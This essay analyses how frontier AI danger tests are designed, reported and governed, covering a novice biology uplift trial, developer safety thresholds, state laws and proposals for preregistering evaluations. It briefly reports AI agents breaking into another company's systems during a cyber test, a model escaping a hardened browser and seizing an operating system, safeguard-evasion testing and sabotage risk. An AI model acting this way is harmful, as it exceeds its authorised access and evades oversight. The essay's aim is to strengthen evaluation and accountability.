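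Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the completion rates and then a "best estimate" that AI multiplies success by between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from the later statistical model. The planned analysis gave a much less precise range of 0.24 to 2.62. Someone who read only the summary could not tell that the completion rates and the best estimate came from different kinds of analysis.

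### OpenAI's 2024 study

In an earlier study, the conclusion depended on the choice of statistical test. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers about five stages of making a biological weapon, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers out of ten.

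With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" and that no difference was statistically significant.

OpenAI reached that conclusion by applying the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. It compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold to 0.1%, but OpenAI did not state the number it used. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

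The psychologist Gary Marcus called this the wrong test. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He wanted a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the result would have been significant without the correction, and that the same score differences might have been significant with more participants.

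Marcus was right that a single question needs no correction, but he knew from the footnote which test would give the result he found more plausible. He also picked the most striking of the five tasks, which is the kind of selection the correction guards against. In that task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time, even before allowing for the other four tasks.

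OpenAI mentioned no preregistered plan, so readers cannot tell whether it chose the correction before or after seeing the scores. Marcus assumed the mistake was innocent, and OpenAI did disclose the alternative. A dated plan naming total accuracy as the primary outcome would have prevented the argument and required OpenAI to report a significant effect.

A strict threshold protects patients from useless drugs, but in a test for danger the same threshold makes it easier for a developer to report that its model is harmless. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm in assessments of a model's risk.

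Walsh also raised the problem that a company which funds studies of its own model will always face suspicion. Outside researchers avoid that suspicion but may not get access to unreleased or modified versions. Active Site had access to models without safety filters and was substantially, but not fully, independent. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial.

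### What the null result can rule out

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a worrying effect, and with nine completions in total, the range of compatible effects is wide. Given five completions in the internet group, the planned test would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the AI group had finished. That is 17% of the AI group, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

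The researchers had expected much better results. They chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

The trial was more informative about large effects. Newcombe's method, a standard way to put an interval around the difference between two percentages, gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. That excludes both the 21-point gain assumed in planning the trial and the gain that outside forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

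Recording those forecasts, like registering the outcome, prevented anyone from claiming afterwards to have expected the result all along. The forecasters then changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

To show that AI is safe in this respect, researchers would need to set a limit in advance on how much benefit to novices is tolerable, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. Drug trialists do this to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Nobody set such a limit for this trial. The planned interval would have met a limit of a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling.

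The participants may also have benefited less from the models than a determined person would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. The models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

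The trial also tested only novices, and in OpenAI's study the experts gained more than the students. An average for 77 people does not measure how much AI would help the most capable of them, and Marcus points out that a single success by a malicious group could be catastrophic.

### A trial slower than the models

The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors wrote that four frontier models came out while it was running. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Registration can have added little to that, since the time was spent designing the tasks, getting ethical approval, recruiting and running the sessions.

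Participants also received new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The treatment therefore changed partway through, which does not happen with a drug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates among the threats to such studies and recommends fixing the version. Doing so would have made the treatment easier to define, but the result would have gone out of date even sooner. The trial provided little direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

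According to the METR post, developers cannot run a trial before every release. The post suggests one about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model still track what people can do in a laboratory. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company cannot do that if it has published the model itself for anyone to download.

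## AI developers' published danger thresholds

Active Site's trial had no agreed threshold for how much AI help to novices would be dangerous. Several AI developers have voluntarily published policies that pair capability thresholds for their own models with safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind has a similar Frontier Safety Framework. Like a trial sponsor, each company states in advance what it will measure and which decision depends on the result.

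OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

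Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests whose warning scores they set in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts, before it recommends a decision. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

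### The policies compared with a register entry

Most of the thresholds are much less exact than a good trial register entry. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningful", and it treats the warning scores as one piece of evidence in a "holistic judgment". Active Site's null result and its later estimate that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed could support opposite answers about whether a model has reached that level. The safeguards are loosely defined too. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High safeguards standard "super vague", because OpenAI did not say how much assurance would be enough.

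The policies are dated, and some companies keep the old versions. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its policy since 2023 on its website, with marked-up changes for several. The list is similar to the version history on ClinicalTrials.gov, except that Anthropic keeps its own record, whereas a government library keeps the register. A company can also change its policy at any time.

Usually only the company itself checks whether it followed its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, replaced the tasks named in the policy with others, and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. In one domain, its tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had added minimal risk at most. COMPare wanted this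 kind of open declaration from trialists. But Anthropic was judging its own compliance with a rule it had written, and it then doubled the interval between tests to six months, explaining that this was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it last revised the policy, in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that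 level.

OpenAI reported what it did about GPT-6 Astra in a series of posts, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls |
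| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, for its newest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |

The evidence was strong but did not match the definition word for word. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The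 decision was entirely OpenAI's. It could have argued that this was not yet "many" systems, but it took the more cautious view.

OpenAI also limited access by offering advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, with plans to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy sets no required rate, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% is a pass. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these could also interrupt legitimate work.

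Whether OpenAI kept to its policy depends on when the duty to halt began. On a narrow reading, it began only when OpenAI classified the model as Critical. OpenAI announced that classification on the same day it announced that its safeguards were adequate, so there was nothing left to halt. On a stricter reading, the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. It then paused a lot of work but continued smaller training runs and evaluations under tighter controls. OpenAI described those controls in its posts but did not set out a Critical standard that outsiders could check them against. No outside body was responsible for deciding which reading applied.

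OpenAI had expected to revise the policy first, but it had not done so. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The 2025 sentence stated an expectation, not a promise, so this is a milder lapse than breaking a commitment.

The threshold probably slowed OpenAI down, but it is hard to say by how much. The two-week pause also followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. OpenAI cited both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. A company with no thresholds might have paused after the break-in alone.

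### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to have stronger safeguards ready before a model reached the next level of ability. If it could not, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026.

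Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns for each threshold. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it does commit to following them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and regular Risk Reports on its models, which outside reviewers are meant to check.

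Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, but it was a forecast, and Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI prepared for the same problem with a policy that allows it to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A trial protocol can likewise state in advance what would justify a change of plan. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and added a similar exception.

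The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". A trial sponsor that rewrote its protocol while a key result was in doubt would face hard questions. However, the rewrite did not spare Anthropic this work, because it had promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its strongest new models in any case. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

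*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its image as a careful company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list of costly choices, such as supporting California's AI safety law and delaying the release of its Mythos model.

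In April Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that the same post recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can evidently slow down without a pledge, but nobody outside the company can hold it to the 14-day rule, which it may lengthen or drop.

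### A threshold stated as a number

One of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated AI research, contains a number. The company considers it met if it can "observe or expect" that AI abilities are improving at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Anthropic has a separate test for models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost.

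In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic added this distinction in April, after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either doubled productivity or doubled progress.

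METR made the main outside measurement after Anthropic invited it to study internal data and interview staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the result, published on 5 November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

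A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the figure alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also relied on the company's own materials, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores and data that included models the public could not test. Staff who used the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows how misleading a threshold based on productivity could have been.

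Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. His worry is reasonable, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, as he acknowledged.

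METR's staff and Anthropic read the threshold slightly differently. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, which concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. Basing the claim on expectations also makes it hard to disprove, since only Anthropic knows what it expects.

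Crossing the threshold does not trigger a pause. Anthropic's plan for this level is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test how its models behave, improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards, and produce a Risk Report with outside review. It had finished one of these, the improved internal attacks, before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, against a target of 1 January 2027, and keeps the goal's original wording. Amodei did not present the delay and the 14-day wait as consequences of the threshold.

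OpenAI also sets a numerical threshold for self-improving AI, but it is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI would classify a model as Critical if, for several months, the model let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's policy would then require a halt. A company working at twice its old speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

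InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI has since proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

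### When a developer should be able to revise a threshold

Developers wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen a model that came close to them, so some were bound to be poor guesses. Anthropic used placeholder tasks in its first policy and later replaced them with ones it thought better. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a policy tied to that score would have been useless for distinguishing it from stronger successors. Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

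These are good reasons to let developers replace tests, but weaker reasons to change the consequences of crossing a danger threshold, because a test can stop being useful without affecting whether a company should pause. Anthropic's rewrite changed the consequences, which is the kind of change that most benefits the company making it.

In the 2025 revision of its policy, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI first published a specific list of those criteria in the same revision. It disclosed and explained the change, so this was not outcome switching in the strict sense, but it introduced the criteria and used them to drop a category at the same time.

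Changes to a developer's policy can be judged against the remdesivir trial, whose statisticians proposed the new outcome before unmasking and whose investigators still reported the original one. Anthropic dated its rewrite and published a reason for it, as with a declared trial amendment. But developers have no equivalent of masking, because they test models throughout training and the people who revise the policy can know how close the latest model is to the threshold. A developer could still do what the trial's investigators did and report, for each new model, what the old policy would have required.

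### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it if their yearly revenue is more than $500 million. They must publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days of the change. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers still write their own thresholds, and the Act doesn't limit how vague these can be.

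Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the requirements in California and the European Union, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law, unless it had repeated the promise in the legal document. Calvin criticised Anthropic's legal framework as weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and as having no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

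New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to a Mondaq briefing from April 2026, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not oblige anyone to follow a framework in December.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a framework that defines levels of risk, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and carry it out. The public may see only a summary, because the Code calls for publication only where it would help to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever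 is higher, under powers that were due to begin in August 2026.

The state laws may not last in their present form. According to Calvin, a critic of the bill, Anthropic shared draft federal legislation with Congress that would override a significant part of them. He thought the federal rules replacing them would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

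## Proposals to register AI evaluations

A developer's published policy lists the abilities it will test for, but does not set out how the developer will run or score a particular test. Several groups of researchers want evaluators to write a plan for this before testing and register it with a date, as drug trial sponsors do. The groups differ on who should see the plan, and some did not have tests for dangerous abilities in mind.

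Machine learning researchers had already tried the idea on a small scale. At workshops in 2020 and 2021 attached to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, reviewers judged proposed experiments before the authors ran them. The organisers published proceedings from both workshops, but the main conference did not adopt the format. In 2026 Vaccaro was still urging conferences to consider a separate track for preregistered studies.

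### What the proposals ask for

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, evaluators file the plan in a repository that records the date. They can make the plan public, share it with a trusted third party or a review board, or keep it private. After the evaluation, they file a final report alongside the plan and explain every departure from it.

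The procedure still lets evaluators make changes after they have seen data. They run pilot tests only after lodging the plan and can then adjust it, and they can adjust the analysis again after a preliminary look at the results. Carro and colleagues accept such changes if the evaluators document and explain them, much as COMPare accepted declared changes in drug trials. But readers also need to know what the evaluators had seen when they made each change, which was the hard question in the remdesivir trial.

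Carro and colleagues worked through six examples, five adapted from existing studies and one hypothetical. The examples illustrate what a full record would contain, but they cannot show whether registering a plan would have changed what the original researchers reported. The procedure is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and Carro and colleagues doubt that it can cover everything a large developer does with a new model. It is also less suited to studies of people using AI, such as Active Site's trial. They leave running a register to others and do not discuss how a developer should act on the results.

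Vaccaro's form is for behavioural experiments on AI models, such as the anchoring study with its 2,430 versions. Researchers must give the exact version of the model and the full text of the prompts. If another model grades the answers, they must give its version and instructions too. The most unusual requirement is a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models the researchers tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the researchers may have picked that prompt for producing the expected pattern. In a danger test, the same history would also show how hard the testers had tried to raise a low score.

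*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the standard also gives full credit to a developer that admits it registered nothing, because it grades the quality of the report and not of the test.

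McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a fictional developer that told the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it would move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions held. One condition was a gain of 30 percentage points or more for novices with AI help, and another was that testers got round the safeguards at least 40% of the time. These conditions are much more exact than OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Active Site's trial, whose result was compatible with a gain of at most about 7 points, would have fallen short of the 30-point condition. But exact conditions can still be lax, and even the 21-point gain that Active Site had planned its trial to detect would not have met this one.

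*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) focuses more on results that are already public. In a preregistered review, they examined 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a list of what evaluators should document, including preregistering the design and fixing a protocol before the run. They left both items out of their working platform, which gathers published results automatically, and assigned them to separate preregistration systems, reasoning that evaluators rarely adopt tools that require them to fill in forms by hand.

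The platform's data, which cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, suggest that a register alone would not allow much checking. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, the published result lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, so nobody could check that setting against the original plan. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare it with.

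### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmark tests. Its first part is about defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, but the announcement does not mention registration.

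Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have since built on that draft. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to decide what they are measuring and why before they run anything, and to record every change to the protocol. In its glossary, the network calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. This definition does not require a public register or an outside party to hold the documents.

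The guide also leaves out tests of AI agents, studies of people using AI, and attempts to break a model's safeguards, although the network says many of the guide's practices apply to agents too. Much of the evidence on dangerous abilities comes from such tests, including the assessments in which GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser.

The network's definition almost exactly follows the existing practice of one member, the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), it approves its experiments before it starts work with the model, and calls this preregistration. The approved file covers the risk, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the form of the report, including the kind of headline claims the institute expects to make. It also contains guidelines for tuning prompts but leaves their final wording open, because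 testers cannot settle that until they have the model.

The institute's reasons for settling the plan early are mostly practical. Testers often have little time before a model's release, and an early plan leaves more of it for checking the work. External advisers can comment on the plan, but the institute mentions no public register or outside body that keeps a copy, so readers have to trust that the final report follows the plan.

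Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of preregistration in AI and cited the institute's practice, but named no developer that registers its tests. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance, which is one part of a preregistration plan. The clearest example of a test for AI dangers with a dated plan on an outside website is still Active Site's trial, which a non-profit ran.

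### A sample record for one danger test

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model can exploit at least half of the software flaws of a certain kind. The invented record below shows how exact a plan for testing this could be.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, with safety filters switched off. If the developer trains the model further, it needs a new test. |
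| Task set | 120 tasks, each with one known flaw to exploit, which an outside tester draws at random from a larger private pool. Another 40 tasks are for tuning only. |
| Attempts | Five per task. The model solves a task if any attempt succeeds. |
| Minimum elicitation | Ten working days of tuning with at least two harnesses, including the developer's strongest. The test uses the harness that scored higher on the 40 tuning tasks. Testers list every configuration they tried. |
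| Rule-breaking | Two reviewers who do not know the running total judge suspicious attempts. For the decision, a successful attempt that broke the rules still counts as a success. The report also gives the score with such attempts counted as failures, and with them left out. |
| Threshold and margin of error | The threshold is half of the pool. The developer may treat the model as below it only if the model solves 50 or fewer of the 120 tasks. |
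| Stopping rule | Testers run every task. They may stop early only once the model has solved 51, because it can then no longer fall below the cut-off. |
| Holder of the plan | An outside body, which publishes the date of deposit at once. It publishes the plan, without the tasks, when the developer releases the model or reports the result. |
| Log of deviations | Each change, with its date, the reason and which scores the people who made it had seen. |

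The cut-off is 50 rather than 60 to allow for chance. A model that can solve exactly half of the pool will solve 60 of the 120 tasks on average. By the binomial formula, it will score below 60 about 46% of the time, so a developer that cleared every model scoring below 60 would often clear this one wrongly. It will score 50 or lower only about 4% of the time.

Because of this caution, a model that can solve only 40% of the pool will still score above 50 about a third of the time, and the developer would then have to add safeguards that the model does not need. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error. The record does not list which safeguards to add, because those belong in the developer's own policy.

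The entry on rule-breaking is also strict. Under a similar rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was too high for METR to measure, so the model could not have been cleared. Developers that want to avoid this outcome have a reason to help testers find and fix faulty tasks before the test begins.

### Tests that testers improve as they run

Testers often discover faulty tasks or a poor harness only after they start testing, so a plan that prohibited repairs would commit them to a bad test.

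The usual solution is to make the repairs on tasks excluded from the final score. The network advises evaluators to use two to five tasks for a first look at how the model behaves, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remainder only for the final score. The AI Security Institute and METR already keep their tuning tasks separate.

The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they would suit the sample record badly. They would leave about 40 of its 160 tasks for the final test, and the cut-off would have to fall to 14 of those 40, or 35%, to keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model at about 4%. The sample record therefore has 120 tasks in its final test.

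Some faults appear only during the final run. For these, Vaccaro suggests borrowing a method from Registered Reports: researchers write down in advance how they will respond to problems. For example, they might allow a model a longer context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, or switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it gets more than 90% right. This method is only a proposal for AI experiments.

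The AI Security Institute was piloting a similar approach in 2024 that began with quick automated tests. Worrying or surprising results triggered slower tests, which could include testing by experts and studies of people using the model. This saves effort, but a model that scores too low on the quick tests may never get the slower ones. The institute listed such false negatives as an open question.

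### Plans that would help attackers

Publishing the plan for a test of dangerous capabilities could show attackers which questions are worth asking. A developer could also train its model on the tasks, either deliberately or by accident when collecting training data from the web. In the sample record, only the tasks and perhaps some of the methods for bringing out the model's abilities need to stay private. The number of attempts, the cut-off and the stopping rule can be published because they would be of little use to an attacker.

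McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the sensitive parts out of their public reports, give them to a trusted independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The institutes could probably do this, since they already handle secret material when they test unreleased models. But the British and American institutes appear as holders of the plan only in the standard's sample text, and Carro and colleagues also only propose using a secure third party.

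A developer could also deposit a sealed plan. Psychologists can already do a simple version of this on the Open Science Framework, which can keep a dated registration hidden until the researchers release it. A developer could go further and publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the plan from the string, but changing a single word of the plan produces a different string. When the developer releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the document is the same.

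Sealing a plan proves that it existed on a certain date, but a developer could deposit ten different plans and later open the one that suited its result. Whoever holds the plans would need to number them and publish the list, so that readers could see how many remained sealed. Trial registers similarly reveal the existence of studies that sponsors never publish. The holder must also be free to disclose that a result did not match the plan. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and similar terms might prevent such a disclosure.

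### Models that change every few weeks

Developers release new models so often that an evaluation plan written for one model could be out of date before anyone uses it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not suit evaluations with very short deadlines. They also advise against it for routine tests whose methods and decision rules everyone already understands.

The AI Security Institute avoids much of the problem by writing a plan for each test rather than for each model. This makes testing faster, because staff can start as soon as a model arrives. The automated part takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A register could work the same way, with one full plan for each test and a short dated entry each time evaluators run the test on a new model.

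The plan will become outdated, though, as ExploitBench did, so a registered test would need a review date. Evaluators would also have to check that they are testing the right model. Vaccaro warns that a company can change a model without changing its name and advises researchers to record the date of access and keep complete logs.

Developers may also keep training a model until shortly before its release. In 2024 the institute was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that resembled the final version, but it had not worked out how similar the two had to be. A plan that allowed a proxy would need to specify this before anyone saw the scores.

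### Registering after a secret trial run

Running a test in secret and registering it afterwards is much easier in AI than in medicine. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could try several harnesses in private and register a plan to use the weakest. The registration date would be genuine, and the report would match the plan exactly.

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. She notes that medical researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a register for reviews of existing studies, although anyone can repeat such a review at almost no cost. This shows that researchers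 can accept a register where cheating is easy, but not that the register prevents cheating.

Vaccaro's form also requires researchers to declare that they have not begun collecting data. She accepts that some will lie, but a false declaration is still riskier for them than saying nothing, as Simmons and colleagues argued about journal articles.

Carro and colleagues rely on outside feedback to guard against developers who secretly run a test before registering it. If a review board asks for even small changes to the plan, the finished test will no longer match it. This works fairly well in psychology, where researchers would have to recruit new participants, but it is much weaker for AI because the developer could run the revised test the same afternoon and would already have a good idea of the score.

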